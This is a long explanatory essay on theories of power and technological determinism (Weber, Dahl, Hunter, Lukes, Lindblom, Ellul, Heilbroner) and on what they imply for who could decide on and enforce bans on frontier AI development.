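# Who is in charge of transformative technology, and who could enforce an AI ban

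## What it means to hold power and to be in charge

Political scientists and sociologists have long disagreed about who directs powerful technologies. Some hold that a small number of people, such as company heads, ministers and financiers, decide what to build and could decide otherwise. Others hold that so many people share the decision that nobody can steer or stop the technology's development. A third group accepts that powerful people exist but thinks competition leaves them little choice. The dispute has become practical with artificial intelligence (AI), because campaigners and some politicians now want to ban certain kinds of AI, and a ban needs somebody who can enforce it.

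In September 2026 the candidates for that role mostly said it belonged to someone else. Ben Rhodes (2026) writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that the heads of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. According to Rhodes, both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, similarly said in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?* that the companies' leaders admit the risks and say they need help.

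Rhodes, who worked in the Obama White House, calls this powerlessness an illusion. He lists measures that people have discussed for years, such as standard safety tests before release and mandatory incident reports, and argues that if the government won't regulate, the companies should agree to pause or slow down themselves. There is plenty to do, but his list doesn't settle who could do it, and he concedes that regulation requires a US government whose president opposes it. Whether these claims of powerlessness are true depends on what kind of power each speaker means.

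### Power and authority

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. That power can rest on force, money, charm or anything else. Authority is the narrower idea of legitimate command, which people obey because they accept that the person giving the order has the right to give it.

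Weber used a bank to show the difference between power and authority. A big bank may have enough power to force smaller banks into a cartel. It would also have authority if its managers could issue orders to the smaller banks, supervise the results, and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. Weber also sorted authority by whether people accept it because of law, tradition, or devotion to an exceptional person. A modern government's authority over a company rests on law, so it extends only as far as the law and the office allow.

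Philosophers also ask whether those who rule have any right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates *de facto* authority, which people generally obey because enough of them believe it has a right to rule, from authority in the moral sense, which actually has that right. Enforcement depends on *de facto* authority, because a government that most engineers and police officers obey can close a laboratory even if it has no moral right to rule.

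Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave political science its most familiar definition: A has power over B so far as A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. His illustration is a street corner. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right sees every driver comply and has no power at all, since they were going to do it anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars go straight ahead does have power. Dahl turned the comparison into a subtraction:

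M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not intervene, and M is A's power over that action. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99 in 100 chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

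The subtraction helps us avoid treating signatures on a ban as proof of power. Every company would comply with a ban on a system that none of them was going to build, so their compliance would not show that whoever imposed the ban had power over them. Dahl also imagined a company president whose officials carry out every new policy at once, until an investigator discovers that the head of sales had first suggested each policy to the president. Measuring p₂ is difficult. Dahl admitted that his formal definition requires observations that researchers often cannot make, and nobody can rerun a historical decision with one actor missing.

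### Starting, stopping and being willing

The power to start something differs from the power to stop it. If a married couple own a house together, either can block a sale by refusing to sign, but neither can sell alone. Political scientists call someone whose agreement is needed for a change a veto player. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, reports a line of thought that treats the ability to restrict outcomes as the essence of power. The office of the Roman tribunes rested almost entirely on the power to forbid and gave them no power to govern.

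AI development is mostly the opposite of the house sale. A company with enough money, chips and staff can begin training a system without its rivals' consent, and each new entrant adds another party that anyone trying to stop development has to reach. So evidence that someone could start or speed up the technology is weak evidence that they could stop it.

Having a capacity is also different from being willing to use it. A bartender who has the right to refuse a drunk regular may keep serving him, because he pays well and could go to the bar across the road. Dahl called the base of an actor's power (money, votes, the right to fail a student) "inert, passive" until the actor exploits it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from bank supervision. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used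 many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening, so even here it is not clear how far it was unwilling to do more and how far it was unable. Outsiders usually struggle to tell the two apart, and anyone who prefers not to act has a reason to say they can't.

### A test of being in charge

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people and institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act when they should. Issuing a warning or recommending a halt does not count as control. The paper distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact shut the system down, from institutional control, which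 is whether someone is in a position to decide that it should be shut down. It observes that the abilities to build, check and stop AI now belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. It also proposes three questions that AI companies, among others, should answer in public. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, but the definition doesn't depend on their remedy.

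A short test follows from it. To be in charge of something, a person needs:

- the recognised right to direct or stop it;
- information good enough to notice trouble;
- the means to make an order take effect;
- enough time for the order to matter;
- and a position in which others can hold them to account for the result.

A ship's captain is in charge, within limits. The captain commands the crew, and international safety rules forbid the shipowner from preventing a decision that the captain judges necessary for safety at sea. The captain relies on officers on watch for information and on the engine room to move the ship, and may face a court or an inquiry if it goes aground. The captain's authority does not require the agreement of everyone aboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of a man carried onto a ship against his will, whose staying there shows only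 that he prefers it to a stormy sea. Time is the captain's greatest limitation. A loaded tanker can need several kilometres to stop, so even a captain with complete authority can achieve little with a late order.

A financial market as a whole fails the test. No single trader sets the price of a share, though each one influences it, and a thousand people who each sell for sensible reasons can produce a crash that none of them wanted. Stock exchanges can still stop the trading with circuit breakers, rules that halt it once prices move past a preset level. The New York Stock Exchange adopted its rule in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Rosenbacke and colleagues value circuit breakers because they are written in calm conditions, so nobody has to find the nerve to act in a panic. The exchange still cannot tell investors what a share is worth, and its power to halt trading comes from a rule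 people wrote after a crash, not from the nature of markets.

AI resembles both cases. The chief executive of an AI company has authority over one company, much as the captain has authority over one vessel. The industry is more like the market because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. The companies' disclaimer is therefore true of the industry but not of any single firm, and Rhodes's strongest criticism is of leaders who talk "as if they are powerless to control the companies they have built".

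### Who "we" are

Much writing about AI avoids saying who is in charge by using the word "we". In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026), who teaches law in Singapore, reviews a book on the global governance of AI by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, and counts more than 400 uses of "we" in its more than 600 pages. Chesterman finds much to admire in the book, but objects that reasons why "we" need global rules do not explain why the people who hold power would make them.

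Chesterman thinks states and firms both still hold power, but of different kinds. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and impose costs on firms. Firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Both may see little reason to use their power towards a common end. The word "we" also obscures who is absent. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none.

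Dahl faced a more abstract version of the same difficulty. A professor can make ten students turn up for a Friday examination, and the New Haven police can stop about half of illegal parkers from overstaying. Dahl thought one could not say which has more power without treating the two activities as comparable, since no single scale combines them. Asking whether Washington or a leading laboratory is "really" in control of AI raises the same problem, because each has power over a different set of actions.

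Rosenbacke and colleagues also find no single centre of control, but they are less gloomy than Chesterman. They consider it workable for laboratories, governments, investors and customers to each hold some power and watch one another. The two papers differ on whether these separate powers together amount to effective control. They might for safety testing or incident reports, because partial participation still does some good. A ban is harder, since one capable actor who stays outside can undo it.

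### Four measures that go by the name of a ban

Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Last year's frontier system may be ordinary today. Many proposals also refer to compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Engineers measure it in operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

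A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set at some number of training operations. It is useful because a company can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the system's abilities. As training methods improve, though, a threshold that never changes will permit more and more capable systems. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cite an estimate by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent costs about $73 today. Part of that fall presumably reflects cheaper hardware, so it overstates how much the number of operations has fallen.

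People use the word "ban" for at least four measures, which differ in what they forbid.

| Measure | What it forbids | Duration | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training or releasing more capable systems | Until a date or a condition | Use of existing systems |
| Compute cap | Training above a stated number of operations | Until lawmakers change it | Everything below the cap, including better methods |
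| Prohibition of superintelligence | Developing AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work | Indefinite | Other AI, perhaps under monitoring |
| Moratorium on data centers | Building new facilities | Usually temporary | Training in existing facilities, or abroad |

Strictly defined, an AI ban is a binding prohibition on developing a stated class of AI. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act aims for such a ban, and a compute cap also qualifies if the class is defined by computing operations. A pause does not qualify because it expires, nor does a data center moratorium, because it restricts buildings.

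Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, want the prohibition but oppose a US-only moratorium on data centers. They argue that companies would spend the money on better algorithms instead, keep using their existing centers, or build in other countries, while China carried on. This is a good argument that a moratorium would not be enough, but it doesn't show that one would have no effect. Leahy and Alfour allow that a moratorium might count as a blunt rule on a "precursor", their term for the resources that superintelligence requires.

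Their own proposal has the reverse problem. It prohibits superintelligence, which they define as AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", and no inspector can test for that while a system is still in training. So they add monitoring of precursors, including compute, which makes the prohibition depend on the same physical things as the blunter measures. Inspectors can easily find a building, but it is several steps removed from the danger, and a rule that targets the danger more directly gives them less to inspect.

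### Deciding, enforcing at home, enforcing abroad

Any of these measures involves three tasks, and different people may hold the power to do each one. The first is deciding, which takes authority and usually the consent of several veto players.

Somebody must then enforce the decision at home. Weber noted that commanding a large number of people normally requires a staff who will reliably carry out orders. For a ban on some kind of AI, this would mean officials who know which companies are training what, can read the technical evidence, and can get a training run stopped before it finishes. Enforcement also requires a government that still wants the rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models (the learned values that make a trained system work). The next administration had the same authority,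 but Chesterman recounts that it declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips.

Enforcement abroad differs because one state has no right to command another. A state must rely on agreement, or on power without authority, as Weber's bank does. Leahy and Alfour would combine the two in a treaty that takes effect only once a critical mass of states has joined, with verification (the means by which each party checks the others) and penalties that escalate from export controls to trade embargoes. They add that countries have a right of self-defence against a state that pursues superintelligence. A country can carry out a national moratorium on data centers without any of this, but a prohibition of superintelligence requires enforcement abroad because a single successful developer in any country would defeat its purpose.

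## Elite rule, pluralism and the less visible forms of power

Somebody has to decide on a ban before anyone can enforce it. In the 1950s and 1960s, American social scientists argued fiercely about who makes such major decisions. They did much of their fieldwork in cities, where one researcher could interview most of the important people and still study large firms, an elected government and a large number of voters with little money. The researchers disagreed about who governed, and then about whether their methods had determined their findings.

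### Asking who has influence

Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) described a small, stable group of men at the top in Atlanta whose decision-making the public knew little about. Hunter was a social worker before he became a sociologist. An Atlanta welfare agency fired him in 1948 for letting a presidential candidate give an anti-segregation speech in its building, and he later returned to study how the city made policy.

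The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who has defended Hunter for decades, describes Hunter's method in *Atlanta*. Hunter collected 175 names of leaders in business, government, civic life and "society", and asked 14 well-informed professionals to pick the most important. He kept the 40 people with the most votes, interviewed 27 of them, and asked them who mattered most. They largely named one another. Most were owners, executives or corporate lawyers, and they lived in the same neighbourhood and sat on each other's boards.

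Hunter also learned that policies began among friends, who would discuss an idea over lunch, try it out on people from other business circles, and then take it to one of two private discussion clubs. The public usually heard of it only afterward, often as a proposal from the Chamber of Commerce. When Hunter asked the leaders to name the city's two biggest issues, 23 of 26 mentioned a business association's plan for growth, while Black leaders named schools and housing. Hunter found several overlapping cliques, which often dropped an idea if they expected the public to resist it, so he didn't describe the elite as all-powerful.

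Critics replied that a person can seem influential without being so, for example because newspapers mention him often, and that asking who runs a town encourages people to assume that somebody does. The political scientist M. Kent Jennings, who was sceptical of Hunter, repeated the exercise in Atlanta some years later and also looked at particular issues. His list included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and he concluded that most of the people reputed to be influential had influenced at least one issue. So the method can find powerful people, but it is weak evidence about how much power they have or over what.

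C. Wright Mills made a similar argument about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* summarises Mills's view that corporate, political and military leaders formed a connected group at the top of American society. Mills identified these leaders by the positions they held, then traced their social backgrounds and careers. He claimed less for them than people often assume. He thought they made whatever decisions of national consequence anyone made, but he didn't think they controlled history.

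Shared schools and clubs show that people could easily cooperate, but not that they agreed on anything or got their way. Robert Dahl complained in 1958 that neither Mills nor Hunter had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases", and he then examined some himself.

### Tracing decisions in New Haven

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) is a study of New Haven, Connecticut, where the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the city's assessed property. To find out whether their wealth gave them control of the government, Dahl reconstructed decisions on party nominations, public schools and urban redevelopment. He counted people as directly influential if they successfully proposed or vetoed policies.

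He found different leaders in each area. Party leaders chose the candidates, officials inside the school system made most of the decisions about schools, and the mayor, Richard Lee, led redevelopment with his aides. The areas were not wholly separate, because Lee also influenced the schools through his appointments, but he had to win an election every two years. Business owners took part in some decisions as one group among several.

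Dahl called this pattern "dispersed inequalities". Before about 1840, one group of old families had held the money, the social standing and the public offices. By the 1950s, a rich man might have no office, and a politician from a poor immigrant family might have little money but many voters. Dahl still thought political influence was unequal, because only a tiny number of people had much direct influence and most citizens had almost none. Most citizens had some indirect influence, because elected leaders kept in mind what voters would accept. Political scientists call this view pluralism.

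Domhoff re-examined Dahl's study in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, using archives Dahl hadn't used and Dahl's own interview transcripts, which Dahl let him see. He first objects to Dahl's choice of issues. Most business leaders lived in the suburbs or sent their children to private schools, so they had little reason to care about an eye-testing programme for pupils. But they did care about taxes, and businessmen dominated the Board of Finance, which limited school spending. A researcher who follows only the decisions made inside the school system would miss those limits.

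Redevelopment matters more to the argument because it involved a great deal of land and money. The Chamber of Commerce's minutes show that a week after Lee's election in November 1953, its officers decided to explain the whole programme to him and urge him to start it. This is evidence against Dahl's view that Lee had to coax reluctant business leaders into supporting redevelopment. Lee had once worked for the Chamber, and since 1944 he had run Yale's public relations. Later, when his aides took a modest plan for rebuilding the main shopping street to the city's largest bank, the bankers said they would support it only if it was much bigger. Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale ruled while Lee governed.

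That conclusion goes further than his evidence. The minutes show that business leaders wanted redevelopment, but Domhoff himself says they don't prove that the Chamber caused it. He also accepts that most of the top business leaders took no active part while Lee's team and Prescott Bush, a US senator and Yale trustee, did the essential work with the federal government. According to a book extract on the history site Bunk, however, New Haven's businesses offered little support, and in 1957 Lee's team flew two planeloads of local leaders to Pittsburgh to show them how much companies there had done. Both accounts can be right, since business leaders may have wanted the city centre rebuilt and still preferred that the federal government pay for it.

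The choice of method clearly shaped some of the answer, since Hunter's questions about reputations tended to identify people with reputations, and Dahl's observation of official decisions tended to identify officials. But cities may also differ. The political scientist Clarence Stone later traced redevelopment decisions in Atlanta, much as Dahl had done in New Haven, and his findings supported Hunter. Domhoff also cites a study of Dallas in which reputations, positions and decisions all led to the same conclusion. Pluralists answered that Southern cities were unusual.

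### Keeping an issue off the agenda

All these researchers could miss an issue that never came up. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power", which Stone (2006) describes as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. They agreed with Dahl that power shows in decisions, but thought people also use it to confine politics to safe questions, by relying on a community's values, procedures and sense of what is reasonable to ask for. This is agenda power, the capacity to keep an issue from being decided.

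They gave the example of a professor with a grievance who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting, but sits in silence when the moment comes. He may fear seeming disloyal, or suspect that nobody will back him. The minutes record no dispute, so a researcher who studied only the college's decisions would find no sign that anyone had prevailed over him.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tried to study political inaction by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. Gary and East Chicago both had filthy air, but East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson thought the main difference was that a single company, U.S. Steel, had founded and dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several large employers. For most of that time, U.S. Steel didn't need to fight a clean-air law in Gary. Local officials worried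 about how the company might react, and campaigners complained that its executives agreed the air was terrible but did nothing to support or oppose a law.

The comparison is persuasive because the towns were so alike, but it covers only two. Crenson partly addressed this with a survey of 51 American cities, in which pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power. He measured that reputation by asking informants, as Hunter had done, so the measure has the same weakness. A harder objection to dismiss is that people in Gary may have made a reasonable choice to put up with smoke in return for steady wages, although some residents did want a law and struggled to get one considered. Without such residents, agenda power would be difficult to distinguish from lack of interest.

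Because of agenda power, a company's silence is also poor evidence that it has no influence. If officials drop a proposal before anyone drafts it because they expect trouble from the company, lobbying records will not show that influence.

### Shaping what people want

Steven Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete because they still looked for a grievance, even if someone had kept it from being debated. In *Power* (2005), which reprints an argument he first published in 1974, he proposed that power can also prevent a grievance from forming. If people come to want what suits the powerful, nobody needs to outvote them or keep their complaint off the agenda. Lukes called this the third dimension of power, after winning open decisions and controlling the agenda.

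In a town whose newspaper, school and football club all depend on the steel mill, residents may grow up seeing smoke as a sign of good times, even if nobody plans it. Lukes accepts that the powerful may shape other people's wishes without intending to, and that both sides may fail to notice.

The usual objection is that nobody can test whether a company changed what people wanted. A researcher would need to know what they would have wanted without the company, and that is the unobserved half of Dahl's subtraction. A contented resident and a manipulated one give the same answers in an interview. It is also somewhat arrogant to tell people that their wishes aren't really theirs, and a determined theorist could treat every denial as further proof of deep manipulation.

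Lukes replied that we can sometimes safely guess people's interests. Hardly anyone, for example, would choose to breathe poisoned air if they could keep their job without it. We can also watch what happens when control weakens, such as when a censor loses his post and people suddenly ask for things they had never mentioned. Dowding (2006) defends part of the idea on different grounds in *Three‐Dimensional Power*. He argues that we often explain other people's behaviour in ways they wouldn't recognise, because people have no privileged access to their own reasons. This helps answer the objection that contented people must know their own minds, but it doesn't show what they would otherwise have wanted.

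Dahl, the usual target of this criticism, had already described when such power is likely to be strong. In *Who Governs?* he granted that leaders shape citizens' preferences as well as respond to them. They can do this more easily when they agree with one another, because citizens then have few other sources of information. When leaders compete, each group can counter what the others tell people.

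This makes a narrower version of the claim testable. If a company has persuaded a town that pollution is harmless, opinion should shift once a rival newspaper or a public health study arrives. If it doesn't, the company's influence probably wasn't the reason people held that opinion. The broader claim that the powerful shape everybody's wishes is much harder to test. I.Q. or education doesn't settle it, since well-informed people also pick up their tastes from those around them.

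### When governments depend on investment

Even a government that knows what it wants may hesitate to act against business. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private managers decide where to build factories and how many people to hire. A government can forbid many things, but it generally can't order a company to invest. It still needs the investment, because too little of it causes unemployment, which reduces tax revenue and loses elections. Officials therefore consider how business will react before they choose a policy, and often choose one that business will accept.

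This is structural power, influence that comes from other people's dependence. It requires no personal ties or lobbying. For example, a finance minister might abandon a new tax because she thinks a carmaker might otherwise build its next plant in another country, though the carmaker may never have heard of the proposal. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this idea improved on Mills, who had described how leaders of business and government overlapped but had not explained why business would still get its way when they didn't overlap. The reviewer also thought Lindblom had shown that a corporation is not just another interest group, like a church or a union. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the argument to the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a large factory under a social democratic government.

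Structural power depends on whether officials believe investment will go elsewhere. A mine can't be moved abroad, and a company that wants to sell in a large country usually has to obey that country's rules wherever it makes its products. Officials may also fear voters more than the company, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business influence weakens as public attention grows.

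The American car industry found this out in 1970, when Congress passed a Clean Air Act that required manufacturers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. The industry was one of the country's largest employers, and its executives said they lacked the technology to make much cleaner engines. But millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day that spring, and President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, were competing to look tougher on pollution. Moving production abroad would not have helped the companies, because the standards also applied to imported cars.

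The industry kept some of its power and delayed the strictest limits by years. But most new cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, and manufacturers would not have fitted them so soon by choice. The case is less encouraging for anyone who wants a ban, because carmakers could obey the law and still sell cars, whereas a company whose main product becomes illegal has a strong reason to keep fighting.

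### Do affluent Americans get their way?

City studies and single cases can't show who usually wins. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to answer that question for the whole United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared four theories. In the first, average citizens get what they want through elections, and in the second, economic elites dominate. In the other two, interest groups have the most influence, and they either represent citizens fairly well or lean towards business.

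According to The Journalist's Resource, Gilens and Page assembled a database of 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002, recording what the public and interest groups wanted on each issue and whether policy followed. The public opinion data came from surveys that also asked about income, so Gilens and Page could estimate the views of middle-income and affluent people separately. They used affluent respondents as a proxy for the economic elite, although most were comfortable professionals and managers and very few were the sort of people Hunter or Mills had in mind.

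Because the groups often agree, Gilens and Page used a statistical model to estimate how much each group's support raised the chance of a policy change when the other groups' views stayed the same. Support from average citizens seemed to matter when considered alone, but its effect almost vanished once the model included the affluent and the interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-based groups had little or none.

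Independent influence is hard to measure when groups mostly want the same things. Suppose middle-income and affluent people agree on 90 proposals out of 100. Those 90 don't show which group the government was listening to, so the estimate has to rest on the other ten, plus small differences in how strongly each group felt. An average citizen could get her way most of the time and still have no measurable independent influence.

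Peter Enns replied that the middle class would often get the policies it wanted even if politicians listened only to the affluent, because opinion in the two groups tends to move together. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same set of questions and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on the great majority of them, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. Bashir (2015) also criticised the statistics, arguing that the model was likely to underestimate the influence of average citizens. He found that they had got their way about as often as the affluent when the two groups disagreed.

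Given these replies, the study doesn't establish that ordinary Americans have no say, still less that they lose whenever rich people disagree with them. The replies do less to weaken the finding about organised business, because they mainly compare income groups. Enns's point also gives the study some support, since a citizen who gets what she wants only because richer people want it too has no power in Dahl's sense, although this becomes apparent only when they disagree.

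The study also could not detect agenda power, because polling companies ask about a proposal only after someone has made it prominent. An issue like clean air in Gary in 1950 might therefore never have entered the data.

### What each theory predicts about a ban

When campaigners want to ban a technology that earns a few companies a great deal of money, these theories mostly help explain whether the ban is adopted. They explain less about inspecting laboratories, and almost nothing about making another country comply.

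| Theory | What should happen to the proposed ban | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule | It passes only if a small, connected group of leaders comes to favour it | A ban that passes while those leaders are united against it |
| Pluralism | The outcome depends on the coalition, and may differ between a legislature, a court and a city council | The same few people prevailing in every place, whoever wins elections |
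| Agenda power | Politicians debate milder rules, and the ban never reaches a vote | An early, open vote on the ban itself |
| Third dimension | Few people ask for a ban, because they have come to see the technology as desirable or inevitable | Opinion that stays the same after people hear from independent sources |
| Structural power | Officials hold back for fear of losing investment, even if nobody lobbies them | Officials who go ahead although they expect serious economic losses |

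Several of these accounts could be true at once, and a failed ban would fit nearly all of them. If a bill dies in committee, the members may have listened to party donors, worried about jobs in their districts, or thought the ban was a bad idea. The bill's text and the final vote won't show which. A researcher would need the committee's private messages, and would want to know whether any member had considered a stronger bill and dropped it before it became public.

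The theories also imply different strategies for campaigners. On Hunter's account, they should try to divide the people at the top, while on Dahl's they should build a coalition and win elections. If Lindblom is right, they need to make the ban less economically damaging for the government, perhaps by applying it to imports, as Congress did with cars, or by agreeing with other countries to act together. Such an agreement is difficult when each government expects the investment it turns away to go to a rival.

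## Whether technology develops beyond anyone's control

Some writers think it matters little who holds power, because technology advances along its own path and people adjust to it. Scholars call this view technological determinism. Most use the term as a criticism and few accept the whole doctrine, but many people assume something like it when they say that advanced AI is coming whether we like it or not.

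The doctrine makes three claims: that somebody will invent a technology once it becomes possible, that societies will then adopt it, and that its social effects will be much the same whatever people do. Any of these could be true without the others. The claim about invention matters most for an AI ban, because a ban tries to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system. A law on how hospitals or police forces use AI could work even if invention were inevitable, as long as societies had a choice about adoption.

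### The case for determinism

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest version in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954. His subject was *la technique*, a term that covers accounting and advertising as well as machines. Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, quotes his definition, which begins "the totality of methods rationally arrived at". Ellul's reasoning runs roughly like this:

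1. For any task there is a most efficient method at a given time, and measurement can identify it.
2. Modern people treat efficiency as the only good reason for choosing a method, so they adopt that one without really making a choice.
3. Each new method makes others possible, and also causes problems that people solve with still more methods.
4. The process therefore continues without anyone directing it, and people change their habits and aims to suit it.

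The second step is the weakest. A town that compares a motorway with a railway can't calculate which is more efficient until it decides how much it cares about speed, quiet and cheap fares. Ellul complained that people had stopped making such decisions. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, therefore reads him as criticising modern societies for letting engineers, companies and markets decide, rather than describing a law of nature.

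Dotson reads the American political theorist Langdon Winner in the same way. Winner (1977) wrote in *Autonomous Technology* that people had accepted the disruption technology caused "simply because no one bothered to ask" about other possibilities. He described several ways in which people lose control of technology. The unintended side effects of thousands of innovations can together change a society in ways it never chose. A technology also needs other things to work, so a country that adopts the car soon needs motorways, refineries and traffic police. And people may adjust their aims to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, an electricity company with too many power stations may advertise electric heating to create a use for them.

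The economist Robert Heilbroner was more interested in the order in which technologies appear. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that the steam mill followed the hand mill because it was the next stage on a single path. He had three pieces of evidence:

- Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time.
- Most advances are small steps, so nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
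- Scientists can often predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades later.

Heilbroner attributed the fixed order to what people knew and could manufacture. James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton understood the engine they wanted, but they struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. An industrial steam engine wasn't possible until metalworking improved and other industries could supply the parts. Heilbroner thought all this made his theory plausible enough to investigate, but he said it wasn't proof.

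### What simultaneous invention shows

Different people have often invented the same thing at around the same time. Kelly (2010) describes a list of parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901, in which five men claim to have invented the steamboat and at least six claim to have first applied electricity to railways. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium.

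That last example comes from *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. The essay concludes that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses, and that AI that fully replaces human workers is therefore inevitable.

The evidence is strong for individual inventors. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had cheap aluminium anyway, so by Dahl's subtraction he had almost no power over whether it arrived. But Hall and Héroult could both draw on the same published chemistry and hope to patent the result, and better generators were making large-scale electric smelting affordable. Their coincidence doesn't show what would have happened if governments had prohibited the work or investors had refused to pay for it. The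 lists also leave out every feasible invention that nobody pursued, because no one knows what those inventions are.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They estimate from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the invention did follow quickly once the means existed, but those means included a great many expensive chips that people had decided to build and buy.

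The essay also concedes that a ban could delay the technology. This matters more than it seems, since a 30-year delay would make a large difference to anyone who expected to lose a job, or to die, because of the technology. It would also give governments time to change the conditions that made the technology seem inevitable. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes a related objection, that humanity is not very coordinated now but could become more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies.

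### Adoption and social effects

Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine nearly two thousand years ago, but nobody in the ancient world used one to drive a mill. Heilbroner himself used this example to distinguish invention from use. He also cited interchangeable parts, which manufacturers tried in France and then in England without lasting success. The method caught on in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

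Countries can also adopt the same machine in different ways. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites research on how the United States, Britain and France organised their railway industries differently despite having much the same trains. It argues that Chicago's grain elevators and futures market were just one of the workable ways to sell grain that arrived by rail.

Heilbroner thought technology influenced social life more strongly inside the workplace than outside it. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive on time and managers who coordinate them. But the Soviet Union used similar machines without private owners, so he suggested that Marx should have said the steam mill produces the industrial manager, not the industrial capitalist. Some engineers said that the typewriter had brought women into offices, and he repeated a warning to them that Japan also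 had women office workers, who hardly used typewriters.

He called his position soft determinism, a phrase from the philosopher William James. He thought technology seemed to control people mainly in a historical period when markets and science had sped up change but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this account, better institutions could make determinism less true.

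### Shaping a technology before it hardens

In the 1980s, a group of historians and sociologists went further by studying how social groups shape the design of machines. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* names Hughes, Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch as leaders of this approach, called the social construction of technology.

Pinch and Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men in the 1870s admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older riders feared it would throw them over the handlebars. Manufacturers tried many designs to suit these groups. When air-filled tyres arrived in the late 1880s, makers promoted them as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win. Speed and comfort no longer conflicted, and most people came to accept the low-wheeled safety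 bicycle as the normal kind.

The history of the bicycle convincingly explains why one design won. It is a weaker argument that people could have done without bicycles, or that an entirely different machine would have served as well. Winner later also objected on political grounds that researchers who study the groups that influenced a design can easily overlook people who never had a say. Bachrach and Baratz had criticised Dahl's study of New Haven for much the same reason.

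Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought technological systems become harder to control as they age. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he treated banks, factories and power companies as parts of one system, which both science and social pressures shaped. As a system grows, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum. Investors have money in it, engineers have built careers on it, and customers have bought equipment that works with nothing else. People can still redirect it, but they have to overcome more resistance.

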